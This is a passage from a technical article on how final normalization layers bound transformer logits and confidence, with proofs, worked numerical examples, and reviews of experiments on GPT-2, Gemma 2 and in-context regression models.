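LayerNorm would turn the same hidden vector into (1, −1), for a confidence of 0.731. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) splits the operation into two steps. Subtracting the mean projects the vector onto the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), and dividing by the standard deviation gives it a length of √d, where d is the number of entries. LayerNorm thus discards two numbers, the mean and the length. That leaves a vector with two entries only the information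 about which entry is larger, but a vector with thousands of entries keeps nearly all its information.

Layer normalization changes the geometry that the 2019 proof relied on. In a plain ReLU network, a ray crosses region boundaries until it reaches the last region. When a feed-forward sublayer takes a normalized vector as input, scaling the stream by α before the normalization leaves that input unchanged, so it never crosses a boundary.

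### A fixed limit on the logits

Naim and colleagues prove that the output of a normalization layer has a maximum length. Write ẑ for the fraction (z − μ)/√(σ² + ε). The squared deviations from the mean add up to dσ², so

‖ẑ‖² = dσ² / (σ² + ε) ≤ d

and the length of ẑ is at most √d. Multiplying by the learned scales stretches the vector by at most the largest of them in absolute value, γ_max, and adding the shift lengthens it by at most ‖β‖. Therefore

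‖LN(z)‖ ≤ γ_max·√d + ‖β‖

for every vector z. RMSNorm obeys the same bound without the last term.

The output matrix computes the logit of class k as the dot product of its k-th row u_k with this vector. The gap between the logits of classes k and l therefore can't exceed

‖u_k − u_l‖ · (γ_max·√d + ‖β‖)

If the model also adds a bias to each logit, the difference between the two biases adds a constant to this limit. Naim and colleagues state their result for a model that outputs a single number and allow any continuous function in place of the output matrix. Their proof relies only on the fact that a continuous function has a maximum on a closed and bounded set.

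The argument assumes nothing about the layers before the final normalization. They may contain SwiGLU, attention or anything else, and their outputs may grow like any power of α. The argument also applies whether or not the network has been trained. For any fixed weights, there is a single number below 1 that the network's confidence can't exceed on any input, so confidence doesn't tend to 1 along any ray.

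This number can still be extremely close to 1. With 4,096 entries and scales of 1, the normalized vector has a length of up to 64. If every row of the output matrix has length 1, the formula allows logit gaps of up to 128. Proving that a limit exists therefore doesn't establish how confident a real transformer can be within it.

The bound is also a drawback in regression, where the correct answer may grow without limit. Naim and colleagues point out that a transformer with a final normalization can't fit any non-constant polynomial over its whole domain, not even a straight line.

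Philip Ball and colleagues had already used this kind of bound in reinforcement learning, in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023). Their agents learn partly from recorded experience and use a neural network to estimate the value of each possible action. Such networks often greatly overestimate the value of actions that aren't in the recordings, and the agent then learns to prefer those actions. LayerNorm keeps every estimate below a limit set by the weights of the last layer.

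### Why the inner normalization layers are not enough

In a pre-norm transformer, each sublayer reads a normalized copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the stream itself. Suppose the stream at one position starts as αe, where e is the original embedding. After the last layer it is

h = αe + r

where r is the sum of everything that the sublayers have added.

The length of r has a limit that doesn't depend on α, because every sublayer reads vectors of limited length. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which can't be longer than the longest of them. A feed-forward sublayer is a continuous function of its input, so its output also has a maximum length. This is true even of SwiGLU, which squares the scale of its input, because that scale no longer depends on α. So the powers of α that compounded from layer to layer in the unnormalized transformer don't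 arise.

But the stream still grows, because nothing normalizes the term αe. If the output matrix U read the stream directly, the logits would be

αUe + Ur

The first term grows in proportion to α and the second stays bounded, so the gap between two classes' logits would grow without limit unless both classes had the same dot product with e, which happens only when e lies on a particular hyperplane. A transformer with a normalization layer before every sublayer can therefore still become arbitrarily confident along almost every ray, like the ReLU networks in the 2019 proof.

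The final normalization changes this. Apart from ε, scaling its input makes no difference, so we can divide the stream by α:

Norm(αe + r) = Norm(e + r/α)

As α grows, r/α shrinks to zero, and the logits tend to

U · Norm(e)

where Norm is the final normalization. This is what the model would output if it had no layers at all between the embedding and the final normalization. (LayerNorm has one exception. If all the entries of e are equal, subtracting the mean removes e completely, and only r remains.)

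An example shows how the layers lose their influence. Let e be (2, 1), and let the sublayers add (−3, 4) in total. The final normalization is an RMSNorm with scales of 1, and the logit gap is again the first coordinate of the vector that reaches the output.

| α | Stream after the last layer | Confidence without final norm | Confidence with final norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 5) | 0.731 (second class) | 0.569 (second class) |
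| 10 | (17, 14) | 0.99999996 | 0.749 |
| 100 | (197, 104) | effectively 1 | 0.777 |
| 1,000 | (1,997, 1,004) | effectively 1 | 0.780 |

At α = 1, the sublayers determine the answer, and the network predicts the second class. By α = 10, the embedding determines it instead. As α grows further, the confidence approaches 0.780, the value for the vector (2, 1) alone. In a real transformer, r would vary with α at first, but it would also approach a limit, because the direction of every sublayer input does.

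The value of α needed to get close to the limit depends on how long r is compared with e. The angle between the final stream and the embedding is at most roughly R/(α‖e‖), where R is the maximum length of r. If the layers can add a vector a thousand times longer than the embedding, α may have to be well above a thousand. Such ratios are plausible in deep pre-norm models. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Sahai and colleagues, 2025) cites observations that the hidden states of these models can grow exponentially from layer to layer. This growth is with depth on ordinary inputs, not along a ray, but it determines how far along the ray the embedding starts to dominate the final stream.

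Kan and colleagues compare this with a newer design, peri-norm, which normalizes both the input and the output of each sublayer. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use it. Here R follows directly from the learned scales. For a model with D blocks, each containing one attention and one feed-forward sublayer, the average absolute value of an entry in the final stream is at most

(root mean square of the embedding entries) + 2D(γ_max + β_max)

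where γ_max and β_max are the largest scale and shift in the output normalizations. With 32 blocks, scales of 1 and no shifts, the layers can contribute at most 64 to this average. The stream still grows with α through its first term, so peri-norm models also need a final normalization to keep their logits bounded.

### What the limit means for a language model

If we scale the embedding at every position in a language model, its prediction in the limit depends only on the current token, because what attention adds from earlier tokens becomes negligible next to αe. Some models, including OpenAI's GPT-2, reuse the embedding table as the output matrix. In these models, the limiting logit of a token is roughly the dot product of its embedding and the current token's embedding, so we would expect the model to favor repeating the current token or predicting a similar one.

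The same calculation fills a gap in the theorem of Naim and colleagues, which bounds a transformer's numerical prediction but doesn't show that the prediction converges. Their models embed a number x as xw plus terms that don't grow with x, where w is a fixed vector. In a pre-norm model, the residual stream at the query position is then xw plus a bounded remainder. The direction of the vector entering the final normalization therefore tends to that of w as x goes to plus infinity, and to that of −w as x goes to minus infinity. So the prediction has one limit for each sign of x. Both limits depend only on the embedding, the final normalization and the output layer, not on the examples in the context. These limits are the boundary values that appear in regression experiments.

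Normalization also keeps attention from collapsing onto a single token as α grows. In a pre-norm model, queries and keys come from normalized vectors, so their scores have a limit, and a head that mixes several tokens can keep mixing them at any α.

Making all the vectors equally long also affects which tokens can receive the highest attention score. Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with eight-dimensional vectors and no rescaling step in LayerNorm. In every layer, at least 32% of the keys lay inside the region spanned by the others, where no query can give them the highest score. With rescaling, no keys did. Brody and colleagues expect this effect to matter less in models with higher-dimensional vectors, where few vectors lie inside such a region.

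### Designs in which the layers still matter

The layers lose their influence only when the growing embedding is at the position used for the prediction. Suppose we multiply the embedding of one token in the middle of a text by α and look at the prediction after the last token. The stream at the last position starts from an ordinary embedding and doesn't grow, so every sublayer there works as usual. The scaled token can affect that position only through attention, which uses a normalized copy of the scaled token's stream. As α increases, this copy approaches a fixed vector, and so does everything that depends on it.

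An image transformer often works this way on every input. The standard Vision Transformer cuts a picture into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adds a vector that marks the patch's position. It also adds to the sequence a learned "class token" that doesn't come from the picture, and computes its classification from the stream at that token's position. Multiplying the pixel values by α makes the patch vectors grow, but not the class token.

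In the limit, whatever the layers add to a patch is negligible, so attention receives the same normalized version of the original patch in every layer. The class token is still updated normally in each layer using information from the patches, and its logits tend to values that depend on every layer and on the picture. The position vectors are also negligible next to the growing patches, so the limit depends on the patches' contents but not their arrangement. The exception is a patch whose pixel values are all zero, which doesn't grow and so keeps its position information. Because the class token's stream never grows, the logits would stay bounded in this design even without a final normalization.

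In a basic post-norm transformer, the first attention sublayer receives the vectors αe without normalization, so each of its heads selects one token and outputs α times that token's value vector, as in the unnormalized transformer. The normalization that follows removes the factor α and leaves a vector of ordinary length, whose direction combines the position's own embedding with the value vectors of the selected tokens. Later sublayers process this vector as usual, so scaling distorts only the first attention step. The last sublayer's normalization also serves as the final normalization.

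Some models normalize the embeddings before the first layer. Google's BERT, a post-norm model, does this, as does BLOOM, a pre-norm open language model from the BigScience research project. If we multiply the complete embedding by α, the first normalization cancels the factor, so even at α = 1,000 the model gives its ordinary answer, except for any effect of ε.

| Design | Logits as α grows |
|---|---|
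| No normalization | Grow without limit, by a power of α that depends on the design |
| Pre-norm without final normalization | Grow in proportion to α |
| Pre-norm with final normalization | Tend to the output matrix applied to the normalized embedding |
| Pre-norm, read from an unscaled class token | Tend to a limit that depends on all the layers |
| Post-norm | Tend to a limit that depends on all the layers |
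| Normalized embeddings | Stay the same |

The logits keep growing if some path leads from the scaled input to the logits without passing through a normalization layer, and they approach a limit if no such path exists. In a pre-norm model without a final normalization, the residual stream is such a path.

### One LayerNorm in an infinitely wide network

In their main theorem, Ziomek and colleagues prove that a single LayerNorm anywhere in a fully connected network without skip connections is enough to bound the network's expected output. In such a network, everything the later layers receive has passed through the LayerNorm. A residual stream has skip connections around its normalization layers, so it can keep growing across dozens of them without contradicting the theorem.

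The argument of Naim and colleagues implies that the outputs of a single network of this kind with fixed weights are bounded, because the layers after the LayerNorm compute a continuous function of a bounded vector. The theorem of Ziomek and colleagues also gives a bound that one can calculate from the training data and the architecture, without knowing the final weights.

The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, a standard tool for studying very wide networks. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of two gradients: that of the network's output at x and that of its output at x′, both with respect to the weights. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the prediction at x. As the width goes to infinity, the kernel stops changing during training. If gradient descent then minimizes the squared error until it converges, the average prediction over random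 starting weights is

E[f(x)] = k K⁻¹ y

Here y holds the N training targets, k is the row of kernel values between x and each training input, and K is the N-by-N matrix of kernel values among the training inputs. The test input x appears only in k, so the average prediction can grow as x moves away from the data only if the kernel values in k grow too.

In a ReLU network without LayerNorm, the kernel Θ(x, x) grows like the square of the length of x, and Ziomek and colleagues use this to prove the growth theorem reported in the previous section. With at least one LayerNorm, Θ(x, x) never exceeds some constant C. This is because the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to an entry of the input, but backpropagation through the LayerNorm also divides it by the standard deviation of the vector there. Both grow at the same rate as x gets longer, so their effects cancel.

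The bound on the prediction takes two more steps. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|k K⁻¹ y| ≤ √(k K⁻¹ kᵀ) · √(yᵀ K⁻¹ y)

The quantity under the first root is at most Θ(x, x), and therefore at most C. This is because the difference Θ(x, x) − k K⁻¹ kᵀ is a variance, the uncertainty that remains about the value at x in the corresponding statistical model, and a variance can't be negative. The quantity under the second root is at most ‖y‖²/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K, and ‖y‖² is at most N times the square of the largest target. Together,

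|E[f(x)]| ≤ max|y| · √(C·N / λ_min)

for every input x.

Ziomek and colleagues give a different constant, N·√(C·max|y| / λ_min), which can't be right in general because the prediction is proportional to the targets, while their limit grows only with the square root of the targets. In a network whose LayerNorm directly follows the first linear layer, the kernel satisfies Θ(x, x) = C for every x, so with a single training example, λ_min is also C. If that example's target is 4, the trained network outputs 4 at the training input, which exceeds their limit of 2 but matches the limit of 4 from the formula derived here. The error doesn't affect their main conclusion that a finite bound exists for any finite training set.

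The bound can be very loose. With 10,000 training examples and C a hundred times λ_min, it allows predictions a thousand times larger than the largest target. If two training inputs are nearly identical, λ_min is small and the bound is even larger. Ziomek and colleagues note that their bound covers the worst possible dataset and may be very loose in ordinary cases.

### Other activations, other architectures and the role of training

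The basic theorem requires an exactly homogeneous activation such as ReLU. Ziomek and colleagues extend it to activations that are only asymptotically homogeneous, with a degree above 0.5, such as GELU and Swish. A further extension covers a much wider class of architectures, including ones with convolutions and attention, if the network begins with a linear layer followed immediately by a LayerNorm. Skip connections after that point do not invalidate the result, because they carry vectors that are already normalized. This setup corresponds to a transformer with normalized embeddings.

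In this last case, the kernel depends on two inputs x and x′ only through a modified cosine similarity:

S(x, x′) = (x·x′/n + s²) / √((‖x‖²/n + s²)(‖x′‖²/n + s²))

where n is the number of input entries and s² is the variance of the first layer's random biases. If x grows along a ray, the s² next to ‖x‖²/n becomes negligible and S approaches a fixed number for each training input x′. The average prediction therefore converges along the ray, provided the kernel varies continuously with S.

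The theorem depends on how the network reaches its final weights. Ziomek and colleagues prove that for some networks with LayerNorm, no single bound holds for all the weights that minimize the training loss. A small example with RMSNorm shows why. The network normalizes two inputs to z₁ and z₂, outputs w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, and is trained on one example, the input (1, 0) with target 1. The normalized input is (√2, 0), so w₁ must be about 0.707 to fit the target, but w₂ can be anything. At the input (0, 1), the output is √2·w₂. With w₂ = 1,000, the network still fits its training data perfectly but outputs about 1,414 there. The output is bounded for any fixed w₂, but the bound grows without limit as w₂ grows. The gradient for w₂ is proportional to z₂, which is zero at the only training input, so gradient descent never changes w₂, and the output at (0, 1) stays small if w₂ starts small.

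This part of the theory doesn't cover language models, because they are trained to minimize cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct token, rather than squared error. On data that a network can classify perfectly, no finite weights minimize the cross-entropy, since larger logits always reduce it further. The final normalization still bounds a trained language model's logits, but the infinite-width theorem doesn't determine how large that bound will be.

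### Tests on proteins and faces

Ziomek and colleagues tested their results on networks of ordinary width, with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. They first fitted a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the training range, the predictions of the network without LayerNorm continued in a straight line, following the trend at the edge of the range. The predictions of the networks with LayerNorm quickly leveled off, with little difference between placing it before the first hidden layer, the last one or every one.

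They then used a dataset of 45,730 protein structures, in which the task is to predict a measure of structural deviation from nine physical and chemical features. The training set contained 90% of the proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms. The test outside the training range used all the larger proteins. R² is the share of the variation in the targets that a model explains:

| Model | R² on smaller proteins | R² on larger proteins |
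|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| LayerNorm before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| LayerNorm before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No LayerNorm | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The network without LayerNorm made more extreme predictions on the larger proteins, and its errors increased fastest with surface area, as the theory would suggest. But XGBoost did worst on the larger proteins, even though its predictions are also bounded, since each of its decision trees returns a constant beyond its last split. Something besides boundedness must therefore have helped the networks with LayerNorm.

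In the second test, the networks estimated people's ages from photographs. A pretrained image network with frozen weights extracted the features, and two new hidden layers made the estimate. The training photographs had the ethnicity labels White, Black, Asian or Indian, and the test outside the training distribution used those labeled "Others". Over 250 runs, the average R² on this group was 0.47 with LayerNorm before only the first new layer and 0.42 with LayerNorm before both, a difference within the margin of error. Networks with LayerNorm before only the second new layer scored lower, and those without LayerNorm scored lowest. All the variants did about equally well on the groups in the training set.

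This second result is weaker evidence about growth. Nothing suggests that faces from the missing group have larger feature vectors than other faces, so the photographs may not lie far out along any ray. LayerNorm may have helped for other reasons. Ziomek and colleagues don't claim that it solves extrapolation in general, and they note that continuing a linear trend is sometimes right.

### Replacing normalization with tanh

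Zhu (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, reported that transformers can do without normalization layers if a simple squashing function takes their place. The replacement, called Dynamic Tanh, is

DyT(z) = γ ⊙ tanh(c·z) + β

where c is a single learned number and tanh acts on each entry separately. Models for vision and language performed about as well with it as with the usual layers.

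The logits remain bounded when Dynamic Tanh (DyT) replaces the normalization layers. Every entry of tanh(c·z) lies between −1 and 1, so the vector's length is at most √d, and the output of DyT has the same limit as that of LayerNorm, γ_max·√d + ‖β‖. Normalization can also resemble tanh in shape. For a vector with a single entry and a scale of 1, RMSNorm is z/√(z² + ε), an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, as tanh does. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that DyT may work well because LayerNorm behaves like such a curve in very wide networks.

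Unlike LayerNorm, Dynamic Tanh responds to the scale of its input until its entries saturate. When it replaces the RMSNorm in the two-unit network, with c = 0.5, confidence is 0.682 at α = 1 and 0.730 at α = 3, and approaches 0.731 as α grows. In a pre-norm transformer with Dynamic Tanh throughout, the residual stream again grows like αe while the sublayers' contribution stays bounded. The last tanh therefore pushes each entry toward 1 or −1, depending on the sign of that entry in e. The logits approach the values obtained by applying the learned scales and shifts to these signs and then multiplying by the output matrix.

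## How confident can a transformer still be once its logits are bounded?

A transformer with a final normalization can still be almost perfectly confident. In trained models, the bound can allow confidence so close to 1 that the difference doesn't matter in practice. But with normalization, a long internal vector can make the model less confident instead of more.

### The confidence ceiling

Suppose that no two logits of a network can differ by more than B. The top class then leads each of the other K − 1 classes by at most B, so

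confidence ≤ 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−B))

In the two-unit network with an RMSNorm before the output, the normalized vector has length √2 and the difference between the two output rows has length 1. The difference between the logits is therefore at most B = 1.414, which limits confidence to 0.804. Confidence levels off at 0.780 along the ray through (2, 1), and reaches the 0.804 limit along a ray on which the second hidden unit stays at zero.

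At a more realistic width of 768, a normalized vector has length at most 27.7 if the learned scales are all 1 and there is no shift. B is then 27.7 times the largest distance between any two rows of the output matrix.

| Largest distance between rows | B | Ceiling, 10 classes | Ceiling, 50,257 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.64 | 0.0003 |
| 0.3 | 8.3 | 0.998 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 13.9 | 0.99999 | 0.954 |
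| 1 | 27.7 | 1 − 8 × 10⁻¹² | 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

With ten classes and a distance of 1, the ceiling on confidence is about 8 trillionths below 1, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. A large vocabulary lowers the ceiling because there are more wrong tokens, but a modest increase in B offsets this. The ceiling reaches 99.9% when B is 9.1 for 10 classes and 17.7 for 50,257 tokens.

The formula can overstate how confident a network can be. To reach the ceiling, a single vector would have to give one class the maximum lead over all the others at once, which may be impossible with 50,257 rows in 768 dimensions.

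### The ceiling in real models

GPT-2 Small has this width and vocabulary, and it uses its embedding table as its output matrix. *Traveling Words* (2023) gives the average length of a row as 3.959. If two rows of that length are 60° apart, their difference has the same length. With final scales of 1, B would then be at least 110, and the ceiling would be within 10⁻⁴² of 1. The learned scales would have to be around 0.16 to lower this ceiling to 99.9%.

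One can also estimate B from a model's worst predictions. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports the losses of the original GPT-2 XL on The Pile, a large text collection. The central 99.9% of the losses extend up to 43.0. A token's loss exceeds its logit's distance from the top logit by at most ln 50,257, or 10.8, so some logit gaps in this model are at least 32.2. That puts the ceiling on the model's confidence within 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of 1. The model also reached high confidence in practice. For about one token in forty, the loss was below 0.0005, so the model gave the correct token a probability above 99.95%.

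Newer models can have large gaps between logits too. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) measured the length of Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer vectors, evidently after normalization, at about 140. The model has 128,256 tokens, so B must be 18.7 for its maximum possible confidence to be 99.9%. At that length, two output rows need to be only 0.13 apart to allow such a gap.

### Bounded confidence can still be a confident error

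In the two-unit example, confidence settles at 0.780 along the ray through (2, 1). If we multiply the output weights by 5, the logit gap rises from 1.265 to 6.325 and confidence settles at 0.998 instead. The normalization is unchanged and the logits are still bounded, but the network is now this confident at every large α, however little the input resembles the training data.

With the larger output weights, about 55% of the directions in which both inputs are positive lead to a confidence above 99%, so this direction is not unusual. Moving farther out never brings the confidence down toward 50%, whereas it would in an RBF network.

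### Training pushes the ceiling up

Scaling up the logits lowers the cross-entropy loss whenever the correct class is already ahead. With two classes and the correct one ahead by 2, the loss is 0.127. Doubling the output weights doubles the gap and cuts the loss to 0.018. If the wrong class leads by 2, the same doubling raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02, so mistakes and ambiguous cases limit how much the logits grow.

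Ambiguity in text limits the logit gaps between plausible tokens, but not the gaps between plausible and implausible ones. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives the example "She poured the milk into the", where both "cup" and "glass" are plausible. If "cup" follows 60% of the time and "glass" 40%, the best gap between their logits is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. But if some other token never follows, no finite gap minimizes the loss. Xu cites theoretical work on simplified models in which the weights that exclude implausible tokens keep growing, while the odds among plausible tokens stay finite. A model can therefore have a very high ceiling on its confidence and still divide its probability sensibly between "cup" and "glass".

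Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, measured weight growth across 104 checkpoints from the training of Google's T5-base, a transformer with 220 million parameters. The length of its weight vector grew like the square root of the number of training steps, so four times as many steps doubled it. In preliminary experiments, weight decay (a standard method that shrinks the weights a little at every step) stopped this growth only at unusually strong settings. The measurements exclude the embeddings and cover only T5's encoder, so they don't show how fast the output matrix grew.

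*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compares the input and output token matrices of OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After 10,000 training steps, the output matrix had changed substantially from its initial values, while the input matrix had barely changed.

Merrill and colleagues also proved that a transformer encoder without biases, followed by a linear classifier, is approximately homogeneous of degree 2 in its weights, so doubling all the weights roughly quadruples the logits. In the two-unit example, normalization cancels the doubling of the hidden weights, but the doubled scales and output weights raise the logit gap from 1.265 to 5.06 and the confidence from 0.780 to 0.994. The logits can therefore still grow without limit when the weights are scaled up, though not when the input is, and training moves the weights partly in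 that direction.

### Most remedies for large logits don't limit confidence

Developers have a numerical reason to keep logits small. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, repeat an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first class should have a probability of 0.142, but it gets 0.091 if a coarse number format rounds 128.5 down to 128. Such errors can destabilize training. They depend on the absolute size of the logits, not on the differences between logits that determine confidence.

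The most common remedy, z-loss, adds a penalty of 10⁻⁴ · (ln Z)² to the training loss, where Z is the sum of the exponentiated logits. Google introduced it with its PaLM model, and Stollenwerk and colleagues list OLMo models and Meta's Chameleon among its later users. Z-loss does not limit the gap between logits. If the top logit is 0 and all the others are −50, Z is almost exactly 1 and the penalty is almost zero, even though the model gives its top prediction a probability of almost 1.

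Stollenwerk and colleagues propose subtracting the average row of the output matrix from every row after each training step. This centering shifts all the logits by the same amount, so it doesn't change the probabilities or lower the ceiling on confidence. In their tests on models with 16 to 221 million parameters, it still prevented the divergence that occurred at high learning rates when no remedy was used. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) uses z-loss and centering as standard remedies for diverging logits.

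Soft-capping does limit the gap. Google's Gemma 2 replaces each logit l with

30 · tanh(l/30)

so all its logits lie between −30 and 30, and no gap can reach 60. The final normalization by itself would allow far more. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports final RMSNorm weights of up to 81.5 in a Gemma 2 model with 4,608 entries per vector. Gemma adds 1 to each weight, so the largest scale is 82.5, and the general bound allows a vector length of about 5,600.

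Even with the cap, Gemma 2's ceiling is extremely high. For 256,000 tokens and a gap of 60, it is about 2 × 10⁻²¹ below 1. The cap would have to be far lower to limit confidence noticeably:

| Cap on each logit | Largest gap | Ceiling, 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 12.4 | about 0.5 |
| 7.3 | 14.6 | about 0.9 |
| 9.7 | 19.4 | 0.999 |
| 30 | 60 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²¹ |

A cap of 7.3 would also limit the model's confidence to about 90% even when higher confidence is justified, for instance when it copies a name from earlier in the text.

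### Neurons that lower confidence by lengthening the vector

Some models have a more selective way to limit confidence, which depends on the final normalization. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes the geometry. Apart from the effect of the small constant ε, normalization places every vector on a sphere. The learned scales and the output matrix then stretch this sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse, and all of the model's logits lie on its surface. In tests of four open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 8B, each output lay several orders of magnitude closer to its own model's ellipse than to any of the others.

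If there is no learned shift, all logits are equal at the center of the ellipse, so confidence is lowest there. The model can't approach the center by shrinking its vector, because the vector's length is fixed. But it can lower confidence by turning the vector toward a direction that the output matrix maps close to zero, because the ellipse is very thin in such directions and its surface passes close to the center.

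*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that regulate a model's confidence through the final normalization. Each neuron is a hidden unit of a feed-forward sublayer and adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. A few neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small add unusually long vectors that have almost no direct effect on the differences between logits, because the vectors point almost entirely along the dozen or so directions that the output matrix amplifies least. These vectors lengthen the stream, so the final normalization divides everything in it by a larger number, which shrinks the parts that determine the logits.

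The two-unit network can illustrate this if we keep the output weights multiplied by 5 and add a third hidden number that the output ignores. The hidden vector is now (2, 1, c):

| c | Length of hidden vector | Confidence without RMSNorm | Confidence with RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0.99995 | 0.9996 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 0.99995 | 0.959 |
| 20 | 20.1 | 0.99995 | 0.703 |

The third number has an effect only with normalization, which makes confidence fall as the hidden vector gets longer. In the ReLU networks of the 2019 theorem, by contrast, confidence rises as the hidden vector gets longer along a ray.

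Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by fixing a neuron's activation at its average, first in the ordinary model and then with the divisor in the final LayerNorm held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the loss was about the same in both cases. For six confidence-regulating neurons, the effect was much smaller when the divisor was held constant, so most of their effect came through the normalization. They also found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

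These neurons matter most when the model's predictions are very confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens of text twice in a row, which made the second half easy to predict. They limited one neuron's activation in the second half to its average from the first. This reduced the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how widely they spread the probability, by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right but prevents very large losses when the prediction is confident and wrong.

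The directions involved do have some effect on the output. In ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, Xu studied the 5% of directions that the output matrix amplifies least. Changes along them moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much on average, because the most plausible tokens differ along these directions. Xu held the normalization's divisor constant, so this effect is separate from the one that Stolfo and colleagues describe. A neuron that writes to these directions may therefore also affect which of two likely tokens ranks higher.

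Baroni and colleagues provide the clearest test of the role of normalization. They replaced every LayerNorm in GPT-2 with a linear layer that divides by a fixed number, then briefly retrained the models. In the original GPT-2 Medium, fixing the three strongest confidence-regulating neurons at their average activation lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. Without LayerNorm, the same three neurons still had long output vectors, but fixing them changed neither entropy nor loss.

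That version was also more confident overall, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. The three neurons can't account for all of this 12% drop, and Baroni and colleagues suspect other causes. In GPT-2 XL, entropy dropped much less, from 2.396 to 2.381, and it fell further, to 2.358, in a control model that kept LayerNorm through the same retraining. The experiment confirms how the neurons work but doesn't show that removing normalization always makes a model much more confident.

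In a pre-norm model, these neurons lose their effect far out along a ray, even with the normalization in place. As the embedding grows, everything the sublayers add, including these neurons' vectors, becomes negligible by comparison.

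## What happens when experimenters scale a transformer's inputs or remove its normalization?

Words can't be scaled, but some transformers take numbers as input, and experimenters can make those arbitrarily large. Most of the evidence comes from small models of this kind, which predict a number instead of choosing a class. Their predictions stop growing, as the bound from the final normalization requires. Two other lines of work address confidence more directly. One removes the normalization from GPT-2, and the other adds longer and longer vectors to a language model's residual stream.

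### Fitting a function from examples in the prompt

Naim and colleagues trained transformers to infer a function from examples. Each prompt lists points on a hidden curve, x₁, g(x₁), x₂, g(x₂) and so on, and ends with a new input x, the query. The model must predict g(x). The curves are polynomials of degree 1 to 6, with a separate model for each degree. Prompts contain up to 40 points, and two are enough to determine a straight line.

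The models follow the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers, 8 attention heads and vectors of 256 numbers. Each number in the prompt is multiplied by a learned vector, so doubling the number doubles its contribution to the embedding. After the final normalization, a linear map turns the query's vector into a single prediction. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 64 fresh prompts each, with inputs and coefficients drawn uniformly from [−1, 1].

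In the main test, the inputs stay between −1 and 1 while the coefficients come from a wider range, [−σ, σ]. Least squares remains exact at every σ. The transformer's mean squared error on straight lines is 9 × 10⁻⁶ at the training scale, 0.04 at twice that scale and 27 at ten times. Part of this rise comes from the larger targets. Dividing the error by the mean square of the targets corrects for this, and a model that always predicts 0 then scores 1. The transformer scores about 0.02 at twice the training scale. At ten times it scores 0.65, which is better than always predicting 0, but not by much.

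A test closer to ray scaling keeps the examples in the prompt fixed and moves only the query outward. The predictions follow the target function within the training range. Farther out, they flatten at two boundary values, one for large positive queries and one for large negative ones, whatever function the examples describe. Naim and colleagues saw the same flattening in a harder task with ten inputs, where each hidden function was a random ReLU network. When they moved the query outward along each of the ten axes in both directions, the predictions settled at a different finite value for each direction.

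This is what the earlier calculation for pre-norm models predicts, including that the prompt's examples don't affect the limits.

### Memorized extremes or normalization?

The first explanation of boundary values was memorization, not normalization. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained over 30 models with 1 to 18 layers on straight lines. When inputs and coefficients came from [−5, 5], the largest possible value in training was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. On the function 9x, their largest model was accurate until the true value reached about 30, and then kept predicting about 30. They conjectured that a model memorizes the largest and smallest values in its training data and treats them as limits.

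Some of the evidence fits this explanation poorly. Models trained on normally distributed numbers also had boundary values, although a normal distribution has no largest value. On the function 10x, a 12-layer model leveled off at about ±13.7 and a 6-layer model at about ±12, even though both had learned from the same distribution. In the later work, one variant trained on straight lines used small neural networks instead of linear maps at its input and output. It leveled off at −0.39 for large positive queries and 0.15 for large negative ones, far from the extremes of its training targets, which ranged from −2 to 2.

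The later paper attributes the limits to the final normalization instead, and proves that a model with one must have bounded predictions. But the proof doesn't determine where the limits lie, which depends partly on training. A model that must output 30 during training needs learned scales and output weights large enough to reach 30, but being able to reach 300 wouldn't lower its training loss. The two papers also examine predictions at different distances from the training range. The plateau at 30 appears just beyond that range, while −0.39 and 0.15 are the limits that predictions approach far from it, and a single model's plateau and final limit can differ.

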